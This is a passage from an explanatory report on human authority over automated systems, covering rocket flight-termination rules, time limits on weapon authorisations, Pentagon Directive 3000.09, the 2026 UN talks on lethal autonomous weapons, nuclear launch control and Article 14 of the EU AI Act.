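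They also have to allow for delay. Suppose the point where the rocket would land if its engines stopped is moving towards a coast at 3 km per second. If the equipment takes half a second and an officer takes 2.5 seconds, that point moves 9 km before the engines stop. With an onboard unit and no officer, it moves 1.5 km. The officer's limit must therefore be 7.5 km further from the coast, and she would have to destroy some rockets that the onboard unit could leave alone. The FAA says that human delay is usually the largest delay and varies a good deal, so companies should measure it by having safety officers respond to simulated failures.

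Some rules apply just before more people become exposed. Engineers place a checkpoint, which launch crews call a gate, on a rocket's path before it reaches a populated coast. The rocket may pass only if measurements such as engine pressure and acceleration are within ranges fixed beforehand, which engineers typically widen by 20% to allow for uncertainty. Otherwise, the flight ends there. A gate resembles renewed authorisation, which requires a fresh human decision because people have become exposed, but it relies on a decision made before launch.

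The hardest rule to set is the one for missing data, because a rocket that stops sending tracking data may be flying normally with a broken sensor or heading for a town. Engineers set a timer in advance, and the unit destroys the rocket if no data arrive before the timer runs out. If the rocket was already off any useful course when the data stopped, the FAA advises destroying it at once. If it was endangering a populated area at that point, the unit should normally wait until a healthy rocket would have passed the area. Waiting risks letting a faulty rocket fly on, but it avoids dropping debris from a healthy one on a city.

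#### Testing and approving them

Before approving a flight, officials need to know that the unit will apply the rules correctly. Vandenberg Space Force Base provides test cases for checking the mission data load, and requires a display that lets safety staff follow the system on launch day. The FAA requires the company to describe every limit and how the system will apply it. Crewed rockets need further rules because the unit has to give the crew time to escape.

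Engineers can still miss something in testing. When SpaceX's Starship lost control on its first full flight in April 2023, the onboard unit gave the destruct command and the charges fired, but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up. The unit had applied its rules correctly, but the engineers had been wrong about what the charges would do. SpaceX had to improve and retest the system before the next flight.

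### When a prior decision counts as authority

A person who wrote a rule last year doesn't automatically have authority over everything a machine does under it today. She can reasonably be said to have it if she foresaw the kind of case the machine is handling, her assumptions still hold, someone can revoke the decision, and someone answers for it.

#### Foreseeing the kind of case

People who write a rule in advance can't foresee every event, but any event that occurs should be of a kind they considered. Engineers who set a rocket's destruct limit, for example, have simulated what happens when an engine fails, even though they don't know which one will.

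Before the crash in Tempe, nobody had decided what Uber's car should do when a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, as Elaine Herzberg did. Investigators found that Uber's engineers had designed the software without allowing for such pedestrians. People cross this way every day, so Uber can fairly be blamed for not thinking of it, but being to blame for an omission is different from having made a decision.

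#### Keeping the assumptions true

The error that shut down both of Ariane 5's guidance units came from a decision that had been sound for the earlier Ariane 4. Engineers had left one number in the software without protection against becoming too large, because Ariane 4's flight path kept it within its limit. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster, so the number exceeded that limit, in a calculation that Ariane 5 didn't need after liftoff.

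With machine learning, the system can change after the decision. GIGA, a German research institute, argues that learning during deployment makes earlier legal reviews meaningless. That is true of a weapon that keeps learning in the field without limits. It is less true if engineers freeze the software after training, because reviewers can examine the version soldiers will use and review it again whenever it is retrained.

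#### Being able to revoke it

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in rain and a shifting wind. Its designers had made the software block reverse thrust and the spoilers, panels that press the plane onto its wheels, until sensors in the landing gear detected a landing. This was sensible because reverse thrust in flight can be catastrophic. But the plane came down on its right wheels first, and the left ones took about nine seconds longer to settle. The pilots could tell that they had landed, but they couldn't override the software. The plane overran the runway, partly because of its high landing speed, and hit an embankment, killing two of the 70 people aboard.

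An override would have helped here because the pilots knew something the sensors hadn't detected. Over the sea at night, though, the pilots might be mistaken. Designers should therefore ask who is likely to have better information at that moment, and whether that person would have time to use it.

#### Answering for it

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. After a lender refused an applicant a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA for details of the score. SCHUFA declined to reveal how it weighted the information and said that its clients made the actual decisions. The lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated, so each could hold the other responsible and neither answered for the refusal.

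The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023 by ruling that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under EU data protection law if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Such decisions are lawful only under certain exceptions, and usually with safeguards such as a right to human intervention. The court was told that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, so the later human step changed little. The court didn't say how often a lender would have to disagree with the score before the decision became the lender's own.

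People disagree about whether military decisions leave a similar gap. GIGA says that spreading responsibility among commanders, operators, programmers and manufacturers leaves nobody with enough understanding or control to be culpable. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* says that US policy keeps commanders, operators, designers and those who approve weapons accountable throughout a weapon's life. But a policy that holds four groups accountable doesn't determine which of them answers for the lorry on the motorway. The armed forces could settle that by recording who accepted the error rate for that road.

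### People who arrive after the decision

After liftoff, nobody can revoke the rules in an autonomous destruct unit. This is tolerable partly because a rocket reaches orbit in roughly nine minutes, which leaves little time for anything on the ground to change. That reason doesn't apply to a weapon that searches for hours, because conditions on the ground can change during the search.

Suppose a commander checks that a valley of 10 km² contains no civilians, then launches a weapon that may attack vehicles there. Civilians enter at random, on average once every two hours. If the entries are independent and the average rate stays the same, the chance of at least one entry within t hours is P = 1 − e^(−λt), the same formula as for the life-support device's interruptions, with λ now 0.5 per hour. The chance is 1 − e^(−0.05), about 5%, after six minutes (0.1 hours) and 1 − e^(−2), about 86%, after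 four hours. After four hours, the commander's decision therefore probably rests on something that is no longer true.

She can also shrink the search area. If people are equally likely to turn up anywhere in the valley, reducing the area to 1 km² cuts the rate to a tenth.

| Time since the check | Chance of an entry, 10 km² | Chance of an entry, 1 km² |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 5% | 0.5% |
| 30 minutes | 22% | 2.5% |
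| 1 hour | 39% | 5% |
| 4 hours | 86% | 18% |

In this model the risk depends on area multiplied by time, so searching 1 km² for an hour carries the same risk as searching 10 km² for six minutes. If people mostly walk in across the edge, shrinking the area reduces the risk less. A square with a tenth of the area still has about a third of the edge, so the risk after an hour falls only from 39% to about 15%.

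Someone who enters the valley won't necessarily be hurt, since the weapon may correctly ignore a farmer on foot. But if the commander relied on the valley being empty, rather than on the weapon's ability to tell a tractor from an army lorry, she needs to decide again once the valley may no longer be empty.

#### What renewal can do

She could send a reconnaissance drone over the valley every six minutes and renew the authorisation only if she found nobody. The chance that at least one person enters over four hours is 86% however often she looks. But the weapon would never act on information more than six minutes old, and she would look again about three minutes, on average, after someone walked in. If she renewed without looking, the chance that someone had entered since her last real check would rise to 86% over the four hours.

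However, if each check takes two minutes and each weapon in a valley like this one needs checking every six minutes, she can manage three weapons at most. If the search areas were 1 km², she could check each weapon once an hour for the same 5% risk, and checking ten would take her 20 minutes an hour.

A timer also relies on the average rate of entry into the valley staying the same. If shelling closes a nearby road and families start using the valley instead, ten times as many entries would raise the chance of an entry within six minutes from 5% to 39%. She therefore needs to renew the authorisation when conditions change like this, as well as when the timer runs out.

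#### Triggers for renewed authorisation

Boardman and McNeish say that people may need to reassess a system when policy changes, when it moves into a very different environment, or when engineers retrain it or connect it to other systems. They expect this to be difficult in the middle of an operation but necessary for keeping control. Applied to the systems in these examples, the triggers might look like this:

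| Trigger | Example | Until someone decides |
|---|---|---|
| Time runs out | An hour has passed since anyone checked the valley | The weapon holds fire |
| People become exposed | The town builds a playground on an emergency landing site | The drone uses another site |
| Conditions leave the tested range | Snow covers ground that the software has only seen in summer | The drone stays grounded |
| The system changes | Engineers retrain the software | The old version stays in use |
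| Other systems arrive | A second company's drones start using the corridor | The fleets fly at separate times |
| People come to depend on it | The clinic stops stocking rare blood | Flights continue while the company arranges a backup |

The last row needs a different default. If a ventilator's authorisation ran out at midnight, the machine should call for help and keep pumping.

Someone also has to notice the trigger. A timer needs only a clock, but no sensor on the drone can detect that the clinic has changed its stock, so the company would have to ask the clinic.

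### Approving changes before they happen

Retraining often improves medical software, but a full regulatory review of every new version would delay useful corrections. Since December 2022, US law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve some future changes along with the device, through a predetermined change control plan. In its guidance for AI devices, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

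Suppose a company sells software that looks for strokes on brain scans. Its plan might let it retrain the software for new models of scanner, provided the new version finds at least 92% of strokes in a test on scans it hasn't seen. Without a new application, the company may then release a version that finds 94% of strokes, but not one that finds 90%. Looking for tumours as well would be a different use and fall outside the plan.

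The company has to fix the details of the test carefully. A version that really finds only 90% of strokes would have about a one-in-five chance of scoring 92% or more by luck on a test set with 200 strokes. If the company made five equally weak versions and tested each on fresh scans, the chance that at least one passed would be about two in three. A good plan would therefore use a larger test or limit the number of attempts. The FDA can insist on that only while reviewing the plan.

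Under Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, if someone substantially modifies it. For systems that keep learning in use, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Article 14 separately requires provision for human oversight during use.

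The main difference is that the FDA reviews the plan from outside, while under the AI Act, providers of many high-risk systems, including most hiring software, carry out the assessment themselves. A company that later wants to change its system therefore decides for itself whether it described the change well enough. An authority can use the documentation to check afterwards, but by then people may have missed out on jobs because of a version that nobody outside the company had examined.

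### Precommitment and the unforeseen

A decision made early can be better than one made under pressure. A range officer with 2.5 seconds to decide can't consult anyone, while the people who write destruct rules can run thousands of simulations and have others check their work. The FAA says that good quantitative rules are "a far more reliable solution" than an officer's judgement about whether a rocket is flying erratically. A written rule also applies equally to every rocket, regardless of how much work went into it or whether anyone would mind losing it.

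At a UN expert consultation in May 2025, states disagreed about how far this reasoning extends to weapons. According to *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (Varella, 2025), Germany said people would mostly exercise control before a weapon selects its target, and Australia said control at the moment of selection isn't always legally necessary. France also emphasised the earlier phases, but wanted people to be able to deactivate a weapon in some situations. Human Rights Watch disagreed and said control should come "at the time of attack, not long before", because someone has to weigh the harm to civilians against the military advantage of that attack. The expert group's later text calls for "context-appropriate" judgement and control, which is compatible with both views.

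Legal scholars differ too. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants limits when and where armed forces may use autonomous weapons, but doesn't support a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. Sari (2026) argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object the weapon selects, so a commander can't fully meet it when she switches the weapon on.

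The valley calculation narrows this disagreement, because what counts as "long before" depends on how fast conditions change. In a stretch of ocean where a civilian ship passes once in 1,000 hours, a four-hour-old decision has only a 0.4% chance of being out of date because a ship has since arrived. Varella reports that Ireland made a similar point about the open sea. Human Rights Watch replied to such arguments that weapons built for empty places tend to spread or be misused elsewhere. A time limit cannot resolve that objection if the people who hold the weapon later remove the limit.

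A rule also can't account for something its writers never considered. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the warning. Anyone could have written his reasoning into a rule afterwards, but he had to think of it first, and he later admitted that he hadn't been certain.

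How much this matters depends on what happens if nobody decides. A stray rocket will come down somewhere, so its designers have to choose in advance even for cases they understand poorly, but a weapon searching a valley can usually return without attacking. Commanders could therefore authorise attacks only in cases they have considered and have the weapon hold fire otherwise, which would preserve most of the benefits of planning ahead. They would miss some legitimate targets, and a weapon defending a ship might not be able to wait.

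Holding fire in unfamiliar cases works only if the machine can recognise them and people have decided beforehand what it does next. When Uber's software classed Herzberg as "other", it had in effect detected that it couldn't identify her, but the engineers had set it to treat anything in that class as stationary.

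## Rules on human judgement in weapons

Governments have begun to write down how much of the decision to attack must stay with a person. The best-known national rule is US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. A United Nations expert group agreed on an international text in September 2026, but states have not made it binding.

### Directive 3000.09

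The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Designers must build it so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As Sari points out, the directive defines an operator as a person, so a second computer can't supply the operator's part of that judgement.

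The directive doesn't define "appropriate". US officials say that the right level of judgement varies with the weapon, the task and the surroundings, and that a person can exercise judgement without steering the weapon, for example by choosing where and when to launch it. This flexibility lets one rule cover both a torpedo and a drone, but it also makes the rule hard to break, because a commander can call their judgement appropriate whether they let a weapon search for six minutes or six hours.

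Other parts of the directive are firmer. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. This is a form of renewed authorisation, although the directive leaves the commander to choose the time and area.

Most autonomous weapons also need senior review at two stages. Two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development begins, and a similar panel must approve it before soldiers receive it. The first review can stop a bad idea before much money has been spent on it, and the second can consider test results. The deputy secretary of defence can waive senior review in cases of urgent military need. Neither panel considers particular attacks, so the commander must still judge whether the weapon suits the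 place where it would be used.

### Protecting people and targeting them

The main exemption from senior review covers autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. An operator must supervise the weapon, and it may select only materiel targets (equipment such as missiles and drones).

Suppose a ship's radar detects six missiles 12 km away, all flying at 300 metres per second, so they will arrive in 40 seconds. If an officer needs 15 seconds to check and approve each interception, she can approve only two before the missiles hit. If the gun fires by itself while she watches, it can engage all six, and she can still stop it if she sees something wrong.

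The sailors' presence is a reason for more automation because they depend on the gun for protection, while the presence of people it might attack is a reason for less because they are exposed to it. The limit to materiel targets is meant to separate the two groups, but it works only if the software identifies targets correctly. In 2003, a Patriot battery's computer misclassified a British jet as a missile.

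The exemption waives only the senior review. The weapon must still allow appropriate human judgement and pass its tests and a legal review.

In 2023 the Pentagon added an exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against materiel targets. A drone boat has no crew, so the argument about protecting sailors supports this exemption only if the boat is itself protecting people. The better argument is that a mistaken shot at equipment usually does less harm than a mistaken shot at a person.

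### American changes in 2026

In April 2026 the US military revised its targeting doctrine, the guidance for staff who find, check and approve targets. The doctrine matters because Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, while much of the military's AI only recommends targets to people. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, citing The Washington Post, says the US military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. If a person chose each target and a crew then fired an ordinary missile, the directive's rules on autonomous weapons would not apply.

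A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If each needed 20 minutes of a person's attention, the checks would take 333 hours, which about 42 people could cover in one eight-hour shift each. A large headquarters could supply that many people, but the news reports don't establish whether it did, or how long anyone spent on a target.

In June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, so the update was due by the end of September. According to IANS, the Pentagon had not released a new version as of late September.

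Congress has considered putting some of the directive into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would also turn the directive's review process into law and give more content to "appropriate levels of human judgment". Systems would have to:

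- let human operators supervise them, and include a way to intervene or end an operation
- include fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- give controllers enough data to monitor them
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

The draft would also create a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could help reviewers notice a fault that several units had each seen only once. The Pentagon's test office would have to check that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

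The supervision rule could be hard to apply to weapons that lose contact. An underwater drone may be out of radio range for days, and an enemy can jam a flying drone's signal. A timer that ends the mission might count as a way to end it, but nobody would be supervising the drone in the meantime. The committee's draft also has no legal force until both chambers of Congress pass the same text and, normally, the president signs it.

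### The UN group's text

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts met for a total of 30 days to draft "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. Its members did not have to agree on whether the instrument would be binding.

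The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* relies mainly on international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. Under that law, armed forces must distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid civilian harm that would be excessive relative to the military advantage, and take precautions in attack. The draft would prohibit using an autonomous weapon whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the law requires.

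The draft's wording on human control is weaker. It calls such control "needed", but says only that, to achieve it, states "should" limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. The valley example showed why time and area matter, but the draft sets no figures, so a state could set a one-month limit on a search and still comply.

States should also make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. The "or" would allow a weapon that nobody can deactivate, as long as it eventually disables itself. Until then, it could still harm a farmer who walks past.

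#### What changed by September

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. The dates differ because the chair had stopped the clock, a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past midnight while the official date stays the same.

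| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Those that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention | Those capable of doing so, whatever their designers intended |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Relevant law | International law, especially humanitarian law | Humanitarian law only, according to Human Rights Watch |
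| Ethics | States should ensure "due regard" for it | No reference |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | No reference |
| Limits on targets, time and area | States should set them | Present on 1 September, and not among the reported cuts |
| Mission parameters | The system can't change them significantly without a person | Still in the text hours before adoption |
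| Deactivation | Timely, or by self-destruction or similar means | Present on 1 September, and not among the reported cuts |

"Human" describes both judgement and control in the December wording, but only judgement in the new wording. A state could therefore argue that software may provide the control, for instance by automatically ending an attack at the edge of the search area. Three days before adoption, in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty urged states to attach "human" to both words.

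The new order suits the United States better. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the US delegation said in 2025 that the central idea of the December phrase was a new term and not a requirement of humanitarian law. It also objected to combining judgement and control "in a single package", because states interpret the words differently, as they still do. Human Rights Watch describes the adopted report as affirming the need for "human control and judgment", the reading Docherty had asked for.

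According to IANS, US and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day, with the cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. They removed a requirement that people review targets identified by AI before an attack, and language requiring weapons to be predictable and reliable. They also removed references to explaining and tracing a weapon's decisions. The words on predictability, reliability, explanation and tracing were not in the December draft, so the group had added them during 2026.

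The United States opposed these words even though "traceable" and "reliable" are among the Pentagon's own principles for AI. The Senate committee's draft would also require records of how a weapon chose its targets. The most likely explanation is that US officials accept traceability and reliability as rules they can interpret and revise themselves, but don't want other governments to hold them to an international version.

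### Groups that people choose and classes that machines apply

The group had trouble deciding which weapons its text covers, because people always define the target to some extent. For example, a commander may set a weapon to destroy the six tanks she has watched drive into a wood, or to destroy any tank it finds there.

The chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, explained the difference shortly before adoption, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. A "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a formation they have identified. If they give the weapon only a category and it chooses which objects in that category to attack, it is still an autonomous weapon under the text. The six tanks are a specific group, while "any tank in the wood" is a category. Nigeria was among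 the states that supported adding the word "specific", according to another United Nations transcript.

Directive 3000.09 makes nearly the same distinction. It calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

Many drones in the war in Ukraine are close to this line. According to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), AI takes control of them for the last 500 metres of the approach, which lasts 20 seconds at 25 metres per second. If the pilot has picked out a lorry and the drone follows it through jamming, she has selected the target, but if the drone loses the lorry behind a barn and attacks a different one, its software has selected the target.

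Groups can also change during an attack. If an ambulance joins the six tanks, a weapon set to attack "the column" may not distinguish it from the rest, even though the commander never chose it as a target. She would need to define the group so that it excludes later arrivals, or limit the attack to the few minutes she can keep watching.

In den Bosch also said that the definition depends on a system's capabilities. The group had rejected proposals to base it on purpose or primary function. A missile battery with a manual and an automatic mode would therefore be covered even if its maker intended the automatic mode only for emergencies. The definition in the US directive depends instead on whether a weapon has a mode *designed* to work autonomously. The UN definition is harder to evade, since a manufacturer can't avoid it by describing autonomy as a backup. It may also cover ordinary weapons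 whose software could act alone after a small change, and states will probably argue about how small the change has to be.

The chair's explanation is on the record but not in the text, so a government that dislikes it could later say it agreed only to the text.

### Weapons that target people

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects, and to restrict the rest. In KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026), ICRC legal adviser Georgia Hinds objected on ethical grounds that an algorithm would be making what are essentially life-and-death decisions, and said better technology can't fix that.

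There is also a practical reason, which is that it is harder for a weapon to identify a person as a lawful target than a tank. A tank is usually a lawful target for as long as it is in use. A soldier stops being a lawful target when he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, and a civilian can lose protection while she takes part in the fighting and regain it when she stops. A weapon would have to recognise raised hands in smoke, or tell a rifle from a crutch. A weapon that finds targets by their radio signals might attack someone who has picked up a dead soldier's phone.

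Opponents of a ban can point out that a weapon that destroys a tank also kills its crew, so banning attacks on infantry while allowing attacks on vehicles may look arbitrary. Russia argues that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm of war. A precise weapon that attacked one armed man might kill fewer bystanders than an artillery shell. That comparison supports autonomy only if the weapon identifies people accurately in real fighting and a person couldn't have guided the same weapon.

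The directive treats targeting people as more serious, since a weapon that selects them can't use the exemption for defensive systems, but it requires only a senior review. The UN text contains no ban either. The December draft said only that states "should" restrict autonomous weapons to "military objects", which, read literally, would rule out targeting people. Human Rights Watch wanted the prohibitions themselves to cover weapons that target people, though Docherty said this could wait for treaty negotiations.

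As a compromise between the two positions, states could adopt a presumption against autonomous weapons targeting people and require anyone who wants an exception to show why no human could make the decision. A sentry gun at a fortified border would be a weak case for an exception, because an infantryman crossing 800 metres of open ground at 2 metres per second takes nearly seven minutes, which gives a guard time to look at a screen and decide whether to fire.

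### Whether the rules should bind states

Everyone in the talks accepts that humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. They disagree about whether it is enough.

Russia sees no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. In the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate called human control important but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. He also opposed moving the discussion to another forum. Under the convention's consensus rule, Russia can block any new protocol, which it couldn't do in a forum that votes.

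Turkey joined the consensus on the September report only after listing many reservations. Its delegate said "must" in the text restates each state's existing duties and creates no new ones. He noted that Turkey isn't party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that requires states to review new weapons. Turkey doesn't read the text as requiring constant direct control, or as forbidding a weapon from navigating, protecting itself or otherwise acting within limits a person has already authorised. It also doesn't want the text to become the basis for a binding treaty.

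The United States wants the group to set out what humanitarian law already requires and which measures help states comply. KPBS reports that at the review conference in November, the United States proposed five years of discussion on optional guidelines.

Austria wants a binding protocol that separates acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. Its delegate said that humans must always stay in control, and that without common rules each government will interpret the law in its own way and weaken it. He complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to the September text at the last minute. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, goes further and wants to prohibit weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 of the convention's parties in favour of negotiating on the basis of the group's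 text. By early September, Human Rights Watch counted 70, a majority.

Supporters of a treaty have the better argument about clarity. A commander who must take "feasible precautions" may not know whether that allows a four-hour search, and lawyers from two allied armies may disagree. But a binding version of the September text wouldn't settle the question either, because states would still choose their own limits. A treaty would help most if it contained firm prohibitions or required states to publish and justify the limits they use.

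#### The review conference

The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the text. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold favours a treaty, but he gives a detailed account of how the wording changed.

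On Friday the proposed protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". By about two in the morning, the proposal was to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". Ninety minutes later both had been removed, and the conference finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

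The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to do this. It will then recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol, Anews reports. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC, which had asked for binding rules within a year, said in a statement quoted by Anews that states had missed an opportunity.

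Any party can still block a binding protocol in 2028. More than 95 countries supported a treaty during the conference, by Stop Killer Robots' count, and in October 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument. Those states could leave the convention's process and write a treaty without Russia. States did this with cluster munitions in 2008, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*. That treaty bans the weapons, but Russia, the United States and China never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons might also be strict but leave out the countries that build most of them. It could still affect those countries if their allies refused to host the weapons or banks refused to finance them.

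Delaying a rule on autonomy also causes harm, but the figures cited can overstate it. Mother Jones reports that drone strikes caused more than 80% of the 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026. That share includes casualties from drones flown entirely by people, so a rule on autonomy would have prevented only some of them.

### Decisions to launch nuclear weapons

Governments have found it easier to agree on human control of nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end their use. Britain and France made similar commitments the same year. Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

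The Lima statement matters because the two countries agree on little else about nuclear weapons, but it is a political statement with no means of verification. Although inspectors can count missiles in silos, they could hardly confirm that a launch computer requires human approval, and engineers could change the software after an inspection.

American law on AI in nuclear decisions is still fairly weak. The defence act that Congress passed in December 2024 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. That policy guides officials but doesn't forbid anything. The Senate committee's 2026 draft would forbid using AI or autonomous systems for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Senator Ed Markey and three members of the House had sought such a ban in 2023.

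The draft leaves out a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. Its ban is also narrower than the 2022 promise, which covers informing the president as well as carrying out the order. That difference could matter a great deal, because a missile from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, and the president may have less than ten minutes to decide after officers have detected and assessed it. If a program has merged the satellite and radar data into a single warning with 98% confidence, the president makes the decision but can hardly check the evidence behind it. Stanislav Petrov doubted the Soviet warning in 1983 partly because ground radar showed nothing, and a merged warning might have hidden that disagreement from him.

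The Soviet Union's Perimeter system shows that a person can be in the loop yet exercise little judgement. According to accounts by people who worked on it, if sensors detected signs of nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership had failed, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a bunker. Those officers would have known almost nothing except what the system reported, and their leaders would already have decided what they should do.

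With nuclear weapons, unlike a ship's guns, a country can usually wait to fire if it can absorb an attack and still respond. Missiles on hidden submarines would survive a first strike, so a president who has them doesn't need to launch on a warning. A country that expects to lose all its missiles in the first half hour has a reason to automate launches, whatever agreements its leaders have signed. Protecting those missiles better would give its leaders time to decide for themselves.

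## Human oversight in civilian law

Civilian law gives people authority over machines through separate rules, each written for one kind of decision or machine. The broadest is the European Union's AI Act. Other laws cover automated decisions about individuals, driverless vehicles and nuclear reactors, and Singapore has published voluntary guidance on AI agents. Some of these rules require the machine to stop if no person is available, while others allow it to continue.

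### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, which the Act defines mostly by their use. It lists uses such as hiring, exam marking, credit scoring, policing and border control, and also includes AI safety components in certain regulated products. The Act excludes purely military systems and leaves cars and aircraft mostly to their own safety laws. Article 14 would therefore apply to a program that a drone delivery company used to rank job applicants, but not directly to the company's drones.

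Under the European Commission's *Article 14* (text as of 27 July 2026), the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Fundamental rights include privacy and freedom from discrimination, so the aim covers more than the bodily injuries that most engineering methods count.

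#### What the overseer must be able to do

Paragraph 4 lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". With the hiring program, they might look like this:

| Article 14(4) | What it could mean for a recruiter |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | She knows that the provider tested it only on German CVs, and can see if its scores suddenly shift |
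| (b) Stay aware of automation bias | The screen asks for her own view before it shows the score |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a score of 70 is a rank among applicants and not a 70% chance of success |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can interview someone the program rejected |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | She can halt a batch of rejections before the emails go out |

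Clause (d) contains several powers. In ordinary usage, the recruiter disregards a score if she decides without it, overrides a rejection if she replaces it with an interview, and reverses a rejection if she withdraws it after the applicant has received it. Reversing is the hardest because the applicant may already have taken another job or the company may have filled the post.

None of the five clauses requires a person to approve each result, so a provider could comply with a human on the loop. Clause (b) is probably the weakest, since people can know about automation bias and still accept bad advice. The European Commission's own experiment with hiring and banking professionals gives little reason to rely on the clause.

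Clause (e) works well only if stopping the system is safe. AI that ranks emergency calls is also on the high-risk list. If a dispatcher stops it during a storm, callers are safe only if staff can still sort the calls by hand. Article 14 doesn't mention people who depend on a system, but it requires oversight to suit the "context of use", and a careful provider would count those people as part of that context.

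#### What the provider builds and what the deployer does

Paragraph 3 allows two kinds of oversight measure, and a provider may use either or both. The provider builds the first kind into the system, where this is technically feasible. It identifies the second kind for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to carry out.

Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a serious enough risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

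Dividing the work makes sense because the provider never meets the recruiter and the employer usually can't change the software. But the result depends heavily on how precise the instructions are. If they specify five minutes per application, a recruiter can review 96 in an eight-hour day. An employer who gives her 400 leaves her 72 seconds for each and has clearly ignored the instructions. If they specify only "adequate time", an authority would struggle to show that either company had broken the rules.

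Authority and support also have to exist in practice. A recruiter may have a working override button, but her manager may mark her down each time she uses it. Article 26 gives regulators a reason to examine how the manager treats her as well as whether the button works.

### The two-person check for biometric identification

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on a station camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

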